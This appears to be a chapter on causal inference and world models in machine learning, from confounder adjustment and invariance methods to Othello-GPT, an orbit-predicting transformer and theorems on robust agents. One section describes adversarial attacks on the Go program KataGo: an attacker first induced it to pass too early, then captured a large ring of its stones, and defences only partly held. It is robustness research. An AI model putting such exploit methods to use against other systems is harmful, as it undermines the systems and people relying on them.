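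Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image networks on 60,000 pictures of three digits each, in which the ink colour tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels in 26% of cases, as often as colour-based labels would have.

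Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the error. If two models fit the data but disagree on 40% of the possible interventions, then under at least one of the two models, any system that learns only from that data will be wrong on average about at least 20% of all possible interventions. More data doesn't lower this limit if it never includes cases that would separate the models, but interventions do. The team repeatedly chose an edit on which the surviving explanations of a network's behaviour disagreed. After an average of 13.6 edits per image, all the remaining explanations agreed about every edit within a set limit. This guarantees the right answers only if the true explanation was among the original ones.

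### Adjusting for a known confounder

An intervention is the most direct source of the missing information, and some systems can make their own. When nobody can intervene, knowledge of the causal structure can sometimes take its place. Consider a treatment that doctors give mainly to severely ill patients:

| Condition | Share of patients | Share treated | Death rate if treated | Death rate if untreated |
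|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Mild | 50% | 20% | 5% | 10% |

The treatment lowers the death rate in both groups. In the records as a whole, however, treated patients die more often. Of the treated patients, 80% are severe cases, compared with 20% of the untreated, so the overall death rates are

treated: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%
untreated: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%.

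Severity is the confounder here, and it creates what Pearl calls a back-door path, a connection between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment (treatment ← severity → death). The back-door formula removes its influence:

P(Y | do(T = t)) = Σₓ P(Y | T = t, X = x) · P(X = x)

T is the treatment, Y the outcome and X the confounder. The formula takes the death rate at each level of severity and weights it by how common that level is among all patients. The comparison in the records weights it by how common that level is among the treated or the untreated, P(X = x | T = t). With the correct weights, the death rates are

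everyone treated: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%
nobody treated: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%.

The treatment therefore prevents 7.5 deaths per hundred patients, although the raw comparison suggests that it causes nine.

This conclusion depends on severity having come before treatment, which the table does not show. Suppose doctors had assigned the treatment at random and recorded severity a week later. The same numbers would then mean that the treatment raises the rate of severe illness from 20% to 80%. The raw figures of 25% and 16% would reflect the treatment's true effect, and adjusting for severity would make a harmful treatment look beneficial. Adjusting for every available variable is therefore not a safe default.

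The formula also depends on several conditions, which Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) set out in *Causal Foundation Models*. Among patients with the same recorded features, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. This condition, called ignorability, fails if doctors also respond to something unrecorded, such as frailty. Each kind of patient must also have some chance of getting each treatment. If hospitals had given every asthmatic intensive care, no formula could have estimated from the pneumonia records how asthmatics fare at home. Finally, one patient's treatment must not affect another patient's outcome, and the treatment must be the same for everyone who gets it.

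As Stith and colleagues point out, nobody can test ignorability in practice. Two datasets can look identical even when a hidden confounder affects only one of them, as in the 80% example.

More complicated diagrams need other formulas, which researchers can derive using the rules of Pearl's do-calculus. These rules are complete, meaning that they can produce a formula for any effect that the diagram and the data determine. If an important confounder is missing from the data, researchers can look for an instrumental variable, which influences who gets the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no hidden cause with either. The distance to the nearest hospital that offers the treatment might qualify. Without further assumptions, an instrumental variable usually only narrows the effect to a range.

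### Comparing environments

When nobody knows the causal structure, data from several environments, such as different hospitals or years, can help. If the environments differ only through changes to variables other than the outcome, the equation for the outcome will be the same in all of them, and a program can search for a relationship that holds in every environment.

Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2016, does this with statistical tests. For every possible set of features, it tests whether the outcome depends on those features in the same way in each environment. It then keeps only the features that appear in every set that passes.

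Two equations from the earlier example show how this works: Z₁ = Z₂ + N₁ and Z₃ = Z₁ + 5·Z₂ + N₃, where Z₂ and the noise terms had variance 1. Suppose that the variance of N₁ is 4 in a second environment, and that the program is looking for the causes of Z₃.

| Features used to predict Z₃ | First environment | Second environment | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | average squared error 38 | average squared error 41 | No |
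| Z₁ | slope 3.5 | slope 2 | No |
| Z₂ | slope 6, error 2 | slope 6, error 5 | No |
| Z₁ and Z₂ | slopes 1 and 5, error 1 | slopes 1 and 5, error 1 | Yes |

Only the set with both causes passes, and its slopes are causally correct. Data from either environment alone would not have shown that the slope of 3.5 was misleading.

The result depends on what changed between the environments. If Z₂'s variance had changed instead of N₁'s, the set containing only Z₂ would also have passed. The program would then have kept Z₂, the only feature in both sets, and missed Z₁. The method is deliberately cautious. It guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that everything it keeps is a real cause, but it may keep very little. The guarantee fails if the outcome's own equation differs between the environments.

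This search needs a list of meaningful features, and the pixels of an image are not such a list. Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz proposed in 2019, has a network learn the features instead. It looks for features Φ such that the same final layer is the best possible one in every environment. Checking this exactly would take too long, so the practical version adds a penalty to the loss:

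Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ]

Rₑ is the loss in environment e, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and w is a number that multiplies the network's output. If the slope is not zero, making the network more or less confident would lower the loss in that environment.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested this on handwritten digits in two colours. The shape of a digit matched its label in 75% of cases. The colour matched in 90% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other. If a network uses colour and is 85% confident, it is underconfident in the first environment and overconfident in the second, so training penalises it in both. It can have the right confidence in both by using shape instead. On test images where the colour matched in only 10% of cases, a network trained in the ordinary way was right about 17% of the time, and one trained with invariant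 risk minimisation about 67%. The best possible rule based on shape would have scored 75%.

Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski proved in 2021 that the method can need more environments than there are unstable features, even in a simple linear setting. With too few environments, a network can satisfy the condition while relying on unstable features, and have a lower loss than one that relies only on stable features. They also showed that a non-linear network can come very close to satisfying the condition on the training environments and still behave like an ordinary network on data that differs enough from the training data. The method can also fail when a large network memorises its training examples, because the network then has almost no loss in any training environment. The slope is close to zero in all of them, so the penalty disappears whatever features the network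 uses.

*Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) notes that no predictor can be robust to every kind of shift, so someone has to specify what stays the same and what may vary. Methods in this family usually assume that causal relationships stay the same.

### Do causal features work better in new places?

If that assumption is right, models that use only the causes of an outcome should stay more accurate in new places than models that use everything. The evidence is mostly against this for the shifts researchers have tested.

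In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of invariant risk minimisation, compared such methods on image collections. Using a rigorous testing procedure, they found that ordinary training on the pooled data did about as well as most of the more elaborate methods, according to *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Chen and colleagues report better results on the same benchmark with their own method, which tries to separate the features of an object from those of its environment. Their method also randomly alters the style of the training images, so the causal part may not account for all of the improvement.

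Tables of data with named columns are an easier test than images, where nobody can list the causes of a label. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. For each task, they picked out the features that plausibly influence the outcome, then trained some models on those features alone and others on every feature. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were more accurate, both in the domains they had trained on and in new ones. The models limited to causal features also lost at least as much accuracy when they moved to a new domain.

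Methods designed to find invariant relationships did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal features. Causal discovery algorithms either failed to run or chose features that worked no better than the researchers' own selection. Nastl and Hardt conclude that people who want a model to work in new domains might as well train the best one they can on all the features. They do not think these results refute the theory, because its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data.

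*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the result is unsurprising. Many of the non-causal features had a stable relationship with the outcome, so they were useful in every domain, while the relationship between several of the causal features and the outcome changed across domains. The paper concludes that the experiments show that the assumptions failed, and do not test what happens when they hold. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it also means that, in practice, knowing that a feature was a cause was not enough to know that its relationship with the outcome would be stable.

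In the earlier example, predicting from causes alone works better than also using a symptom only if the data shift enough. Suppose the example also has a symptom, Z₄ = Z₃ + N₄, where N₄ has variance 1. A model that predicts Z₃ from its two causes has an average squared error of 1. A model that also uses the symptom has an error of 0.5, because it averages two equally good sources of information. If the variance of N₄ changes to v in a new place, the second model's error becomes (1 + v)/4. The first model is better only if v is greater than 3. At v = 9, the second model's error is 2.5, while the first model's is still 1.

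Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* They give two reasons why invariance methods often lose to ordinary training. The available environments are usually not enough to identify which features are invariant, and even when they are, those features may predict poorly where people want to use the model. One example is a diagram of skin cancer with its causes and two symptoms, where two populations differ in skin tone, which affects one of the symptoms. A model that uses only the causes is safe. A model that also uses the other symptom may be better, but the diagram doesn't show whether that symptom really is unaffected.

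A few labelled examples from the new place can settle this. Kostin and colleagues prove, for linear models and ample data from the old place, that an algorithm can pick the best of k candidate models if that model's error is lower than the others' by more than about log(k)/n, where n is the number of labelled examples from the new place. If the difference is smaller, no algorithm can do so reliably. In the calculation above, the two models' errors differ by 1.5 at v = 9, so a handful of examples would probably be enough. At v = 3.1 they differ by only 0.025, which would take many more examples to detect, but choosing the wrong model would increase the error only slightly.

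*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) describes a network that predicts intensive care patients' outcomes using only the variables selected by a causal discovery step. Trained on patients aged up to 75, the network remained accurate when tested on older ones. A version that also received the non-causal variables did better.

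Nastl and Hardt tested prediction in settings where nobody acts on the prediction, so their results do not reduce the need for causal knowledge when somebody wants to change the outcome.

### Learning from simulated interventions

A simulator can supply interventions that nobody could carry out in reality. A program that contains all the equations of an artificial world can set any variable and compute what happens. Causal foundation models are neural networks trained on very large numbers of such worlds. Stith and colleagues describe the training as a loop:

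1. The program draws a random structural causal model, with its diagram, equations and noise.
2. It generates an observational dataset from that model.
3. It sets the treatment to chosen values in the same world and computes the outcomes.
4. The network receives only the observational dataset and learns to predict the results of step 3.

The network must be trained on simulated data, because no real dataset records what happened to the same person both with and without a treatment. Once trained, it takes a real dataset as input and estimates the effect of a treatment in one pass, without further training.

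The hierarchy theorem applies here as well, so the missing information must come from the choice of artificial worlds. Suppose a network has trained only on worlds in which X causes Y and there are no hidden factors. Given the data from the 80% example, it will output 0.8 with high confidence. A network trained only on worlds in which a hidden factor causes both will output 0.5. If the training worlds were an even mixture of the two, and both kinds produced such data equally often, the ideal output would give 0.8 and 0.5 equal probability, with an average of 0.65. A million more rows of data would not change that. Stith and colleagues cite a proof of the general result that, as the dataset grows, the estimate approaches the true effect if and only if observational data determine the effect in the kinds of worlds the simulator can produce.

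The first three such models handle this differently. CausalPFN was trained only on worlds that satisfy the conditions for back-door adjustment. CausalFM consists of separate models for different sets of assumptions, including one for instrumental variables. Do-PFN's training also included worlds with hidden confounders, so that it could report greater uncertainty when the data does not determine the effect.

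Stith and colleagues compared them with standard methods on two versions of data from a well-known study of job training and earnings, one with 16,177 people and the other with 2,675. The people's characteristics were real, but a fitted model generated the outcomes, so the true effects were known. One of the standard methods, the T-learner, trains separate predictors for treated and untreated people and subtracts one prediction from the other. Another, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to people whose treatment was unusual for someone like them, and estimates only the average effect.

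| Method | Error for individuals, in thousands of dollars (larger / smaller dataset) | Relative error of the average effect (larger / smaller dataset) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 8.97 / 14.00 | 0.17 / 0.24 | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 11.96 / 20.20 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 115 seconds |
| CausalFM | 12.34 / 22.27 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 31 seconds |
| T-learner | 9.04 / 13.65 | 0.28 / 0.04 | 30 minutes |
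| Inverse probability weighting | – | 0.15 / 0.08 | – |

CausalPFN estimated individual effects about as well as a carefully tuned T-learner, in about a hundredth of the time. The other two methods estimated the average effect at only a small fraction of its true size. Their errors were nearly the same on both datasets, which suggests that their estimates are systematically biased towards zero.

In this benchmark, the outcomes depend only on characteristics that the methods are given, so ignorability holds by construction. CausalPFN's simulator also built in this assumption. The benchmark therefore tests how well a network estimates an effect when the main causal assumption is true, and the results are little evidence of how well it would do on data with hidden confounders.

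Other weaknesses also come from the simulator. Stith and colleagues cite work that found a bias in some of these models' estimates of average effects, probably because their artificial worlds contained too little confounding. Other researchers found that the models make errors when the input includes a variable that the treatment affects, such as severity recorded a week after treatment. Nobody has yet published research on what makes a good collection of artificial worlds for this purpose. A model's estimates improved considerably when researchers gave it real knowledge of the variables' causal order, even if that knowledge was incomplete.

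Analysts can also do the causal reasoning themselves and use a pretrained network only for the predictions that the adjustment requires. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach with TabPFN, a network trained on simulated tables to make ordinary predictions. TabPFN estimated how likely each person was to receive a treatment and what outcome to expect, and a standard formula combined the two estimates. In a difficult simulation, where the confounders were visible only in a distorted form, TabPFN and similar networks were off by less than 10% of the true effect on average, compared with 15% for the best conventional method. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect about 90% of the time, compared with 66%. With 5,000 people, TabPFN's error fell below 2%. Here too the researchers made sure that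 the causal assumptions held. Better prediction improved the causal estimates because the analysts had already turned the causal question into prediction problems.

Simulators can also train language models. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) reports training a language model on causal questions about small programs with meaningless variable names, using correct answers computed by a simulator. The language model improved on new programs of the same kind, on medical examples in code and in ordinary language, and on causal problems written by other researchers. These questions describe the causal model in code or words, so the training teaches a language model to work out the effect of an intervention from a given causal structure. Finding that structure in data is a separate task, which the hierarchy theorem still limits.

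## Whether accurate prediction produces a model of the mechanism

A network trained only to predict might still learn how its subject works, because knowing the mechanism is one way to predict well. Researchers call such knowledge a world model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term is still loosely defined and people use it for both video generators and learned simulators. Here it means an internal representation of how an environment works that a system can use to predict the results of actions.

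High accuracy on ordinary test data cannot show whether a network has a world model, because a collection of shortcuts may score just as well. Researchers have therefore looked inside networks, given them new tasks, and searched for situations in which they fail. Others have tried to prove how robust a system must be to guarantee that it has learned the mechanism.

### A board inside a network that never saw one

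In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The moves so far determine which moves are legal next, but working this out seems to require knowing the whole board, and a single move can change many squares.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on such lists of moves. The model received neither a board nor the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves. It might have learned surface patterns in the lists, or it might have kept track of the board.

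To find out, the researchers trained a probe, a separate small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input and predicts whether each square is black, white or empty. A probe with a non-linear step did this accurately, while a linear one did poorly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that this was because the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than its colour, so the code for a black disc changes with every move. A linear probe works well when the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty". According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), it works even on a single-layer version of the network.

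A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Li and colleagues therefore edited the network's internal activity to match a different board, and the predicted moves changed to suit that board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a simpler edit that the linear code makes possible, in which adding the direction for "mine" to an empty square's representation is enough to change the predicted moves. Richens and Everitt point out that such edits also worked for boards outside the training distribution.

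The edits are interventions on the network, and they are better evidence than the probe alone because they show that the board representation affects the predicted moves. They don't show that the network would use the board for any other purpose.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law of gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions very well by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law of force.

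They simulated planets' orbits in ten million different solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the planets' next positions. The transformer had 109 million parameters. Each coordinate was a token representing one of 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. On new solar systems, the predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions (R² above 0.9999).

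Next they fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on a new task. The task was to output the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this a simple calculation from the masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

For our own solar system, they gave the network 1% of the true forces as examples, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law that its outputs followed. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got five different laws, including

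F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

When they trained a comparison model directly on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the comparison model received the masses as inputs. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a list of positions contains very little information about that mass, since a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass. Some of the transformer's error may therefore come from missing information. But three of the five fitted laws do not contain the distance, and a network that used Newton's law without knowing a planet's mass would still predict a weaker force further from the sun.

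#### The inductive-bias probe

The force test checks one quantity. Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, based on how a network fills in gaps when it learns from very little data. These tendencies are its inductive bias. If a network has learned that Othello games are about boards, then two lists of moves that lead to the same board should look the same to it, whatever it learns next. The test for Othello works like this:

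1. Give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on a small number of games labelled in this way.
3. Record its predictions for other games.
4. Repeat with new random labels, and compare the predictions across all the repetitions.

One score measures how consistently the network gives the same prediction for games that end in the same board. The other measures how well it tells different boards apart. For both, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network could score high on the first by giving the same answer to everything, so both are needed.

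Vafa and colleagues ran this test on five types of network, each with and without earlier training on Othello moves. The trained networks' top prediction was a legal move at least about 90% of the time.

| Network | Same board treated alike: untrained / trained | Different boards told apart: untrained / trained |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 / 0.63 | 0.99 / 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.61 |
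| Transformer | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.84 / 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 / 0.68 | 0.93 / 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.69 |

Training on moves made four of the five networks treat identical boards more alike, but it made all five worse at telling different boards apart. This is probably because different boards can allow the same legal moves, and a network that only has to predict legal moves can confuse those boards without making errors. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks did give more similar predictions for different boards when the legal moves were the same. They also fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board. It often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the true one, so it had recovered "enough of" the board to predict legal moves.

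The orbit test used 100 small datasets in which the label was a linear function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The transformer often made similar predictions for solar systems in very different states and different predictions for systems in similar states.

These results seem to conflict with the probes of Othello-GPT because the two methods measure different things. Nanda and colleagues trained their probe on up to 3.5 million games with the correct board as the label, so it could pick out any board information the network contained. The inductive-bias test gives the network only a few examples of a new task, so the network does well only if it uses the board by default. A network can contain a readable board and use it to choose moves, yet still rely on something else when it learns a new task. People usually want a world model to help with problems the network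 wasn't trained on, and the inductive-bias test comes closer to measuring that. Networks that did better on this test also did better when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to answer questions about the board, such as which player had more discs.

### Which changes to training bring out the forces

Vafa and colleagues showed that one network had not learned Newton's law, but did not explain why. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason and found three obstacles.

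The first was how the coordinates were turned into tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins is represented by a list of numbers that is random at the start of training, so the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that it had learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of a bin's true position had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds of points. Without accurate positions, a network cannot compute the distances it needs to calculate forces.

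In a simpler setting with one-dimensional waves, they measured how the error in this map depends on the number of bins V and the amount of training data D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Finer bins make positions more precise, but with ten times as many bins, a network would need about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

Using the coordinates directly as numbers avoids this problem, but errors can then build up. The network predicts a path by feeding each prediction back in as input, and small errors add up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Vafa and colleagues had tried plain numbers and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, plain numbers gave more accurate paths than tokens at every amount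 of data they tested.

Even then, the network did not learn a Newtonian model. The third obstacle was how many past positions it received as input. With the previous 100 positions, it encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When the researchers cut the input to two positions, it encoded the force better (about 0.999) than the shape (about 0.9).

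Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's laws. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse reliably, so it has to compute something like the acceleration. A network given 100 positions can extend the curve without doing so.

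The network that extended the curve also predicted better, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out errors. Anyone choosing between the two networks by their accuracy on ordinary orbits would have picked the one that represented force less precisely. In the earlier three-equation example, training moved away from the causally correct slope because it, too, predicted less accurately.

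The difference should matter after an intervention. Suppose a collision changes a planet's velocity. Until 100 new positions have been recorded, the 100 most recent positions come from two different ellipses, and no single ellipse fits them. Two positions recorded after the collision are enough to predict the new orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

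The study's evidence also differs from that of Vafa and colleagues. It used linear probes to show that force is present in the network's activity, but it did not fine-tune the two-position network to see whether it would output Newton's law. The task was also easier, because the sun's gravitational pull was the same in every example and the network never had to work out a mass. The study still shows that the original failure was not a general limit of transformers. It also shows that people had to know what kind of law they were looking for to choose the right restriction. Someone studying an unknown system would not know that two time steps are enough.

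### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a simple trick

A program can be far better than any human at a task and still lack a rule that beginners learn. KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search then tries possible continuations. Users can make KataGo stronger by raising the number of positions it examines per move, called visits.

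In Go, players capture a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. It could query KataGo's network but could not see its parameters. It first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, which led KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

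The attacker won all of its 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It also won 97% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best human players. With ten million visits, when a single move can take over an hour, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Human amateurs beat the attacker easily.

People can use the attack too. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several other leading programs.

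KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved network, it started winning again with a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later networks and two further defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer.

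| Version of the program | Games lost to a newly trained cyclic attacker | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo May 2024, with newer attacks added | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | 78% | 65,536 |

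The defences did make attacks harder. The December 2023 network lost only 27% of games to the same attacker at 65,536 visits, as the research organisation FAR.AI reports in *Beyond the Board*. Finding a new attack after the nine rounds took about a quarter of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of that computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The tests included no network newer than May 2024, so they don't show how well later versions defend themselves.

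KataGo's search applies the exact rules of Go, so the program has a perfect model of what each move does. Its weakness is in its learned estimate of which groups are safe. If training had taught it the general rule, a new shape or size of ring would not matter, as it hardly does to a human player. Instead, each round of training protected it mainly against the kinds of ring it had already met. KataGo's developer suggested that the network judges groups by a local procedure that fails on larger ones, and that the convolutional design might be the cause. The result with the transformer makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits the mistake.

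A system's average strength is a poor guide to its worst-case performance. KataGo had played millions of games, but almost none contained the situations that an opponent searching for weaknesses would create.

### When an agent must have learned a causal model

All these systems failed under some conditions. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that copes well enough with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, however it was trained.

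They consider an agent that makes one decision in an environment of causally connected variables. The decision and some of the variables determine the agent's payoff, or utility. Its regret is the gap between its expected payoff and that of the best possible policy. The changes are either local interventions or mixtures of them. A local intervention alters a variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as setting it to 1 or flipping its value. A mixture applies one of several interventions at random.

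The theorem states that if the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions, its choices determine an approximate causal model of all variables that influence the payoff. In this model, the probability of each variable given its direct causes is within γ(δ) of the true value. This bound is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. When δ is above zero, the model may also miss weak causal links.

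#### Recovering the model from the agent's choices

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. In the earlier example, two variables, X and Y, agree 80% of the time. Setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.8 if X causes Y, and 0.5 if it does not.

Suppose an agent bets on the value of Y and wins one point if it is right. An observer wants to know p, the probability that Y is 1 when someone sets X to 1. The observer announces that, with probability q, someone will set X to 1 and leave Y alone, and will otherwise set Y to 0. Y is then 1 with probability q·p. An agent without regret bets on 1 if q·p is above a half and on 0 if it is below.

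The observer lowers q from 1 until the agent switches. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, then 0.625·p = 0.5, so p = 0.8 and X causes Y. If it switches to 0 as soon as q drops below 1, then p = 0.5. The observer has learned the effect of an intervention only from the agent's bets and the payoff rules. By repeating this with other variables and settings, the observer can reconstruct the whole diagram and its probabilities, including those of variables the agent never sees.

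An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. Betting on the wrong side gives it an average regret of |1 − 2qp|, so an agent with regret of at most δ can switch only where |1 − 2qp| is at most δ. If it switches at q = 0.625 and δ is 0.05, then p lies between 0.76 and 0.84. The range widens in proportion to δ, consistent with the theorem. At δ = 0.6, an agent could bet on 0 in every mixture, and the observer would learn nothing from them.

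Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret after any such change. They tested the recovery method on 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables and measured how errors in the recovered diagrams and probabilities depended on regret.

#### What the theorem assumes

The agent knows which intervention has taken place but cannot practise in the changed environment. Giving it this knowledge strengthens the result, since coping with unannounced changes is at least as hard. Other assumptions narrow the result. The best decision must depend on the environment, or the agent would have nothing to learn. The agent's decision must also not affect the variables that determine the payoff. This fits prediction tasks but excludes most of reinforcement learning, though the authors expect the result to extend to such cases.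 Under these assumptions, the result holds for almost all environments, except those with finely tuned probabilities.

The most demanding assumption is that regret stays low under every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable. No test of a real system comes close to covering all these mixtures. The theorem also does not establish that training will produce an agent with such low regret. If the training data do not determine the causal structure, no training method can guarantee low regret under all the interventions. By the causal hierarchy theorem, observational data almost never determine that structure.

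The theorem shows that anyone who could observe all the agent's choices could compute the causal model from them. The agent need not contain a diagram of that model in any recognisable form. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, researchers located a representation of the board in the network's activity but did not show that it was complete.

### Many goals, and agents that look one step ahead

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to agents that act over many steps. The environment now stays the same and the goals change. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's success rate must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible rate.

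What they recover from the agent's choices is P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.24 for goals with 11 subgoals and 0.07 for goals with 101. Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that is only half as successful as the best possible one on goals with 101 subgoals still determines P to within 0.1.

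This proof also uses the point where the agent switches goals. Suppose a robot can press a button repeatedly, and each press turns on a light with an unknown probability. For its next 100 presses, the robot can choose the goal that the light comes on at most r times or the goal that it comes on more than r times, and its first action must show which it chose. "More than r" is the better choice when r is small, and "at most r" is better when r is large. As r increases, a perfect agent switches near the median number of successes, so if it switches at r = 30, the probability is about 0.3.

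Richens and colleagues prove, however, that if an agent only has to reach goals in the very next step, an observer can't infer anything about any single transition probability from its choices, even if it is perfect at those goals. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It presses button A rather than button B whether A works 90% of the time and B 10%, or A works 3% of the time and B 2%. A table of the best action for each goal is enough. Over many steps this is no longer true, because the agent has to compare uncertain plans, and the comparison depends on the actual probabilities.

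The assumptions are again strict. The agent observes the whole state of the environment, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change. The world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, but unlike a causal model, it does not show which of two variables affects the other when both change in the same step. An agent could therefore perform perfectly on every goal in its own environment without knowing what would happen if someone intervened on one of those variables. An agent needs more causal knowledge to cope with new environments than with new goals.

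### Systems that are robust to some changes only

Real systems satisfy neither theorem's conditions in full. Richens and colleagues tested such a case by training agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the error bound guaranteed nothing. A simplified version of their method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. Similarly, Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to a smaller set of interventions to have learned part of the causal model.

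Partial robustness is therefore evidence of partial knowledge, but it doesn't show which parts are missing. KataGo would look excellent in any test that averages over ordinary games, and its agreement with strong players in millions of positions doesn't show whether it understands rings of stones. The orbit network stayed accurate on solar systems it had never seen because they came from the same simulator as its training data. Good performance under one kind of shift is evidence that a system will handle changes that affect the same variables in similar ways, but much weaker evidence that it will handle other changes.

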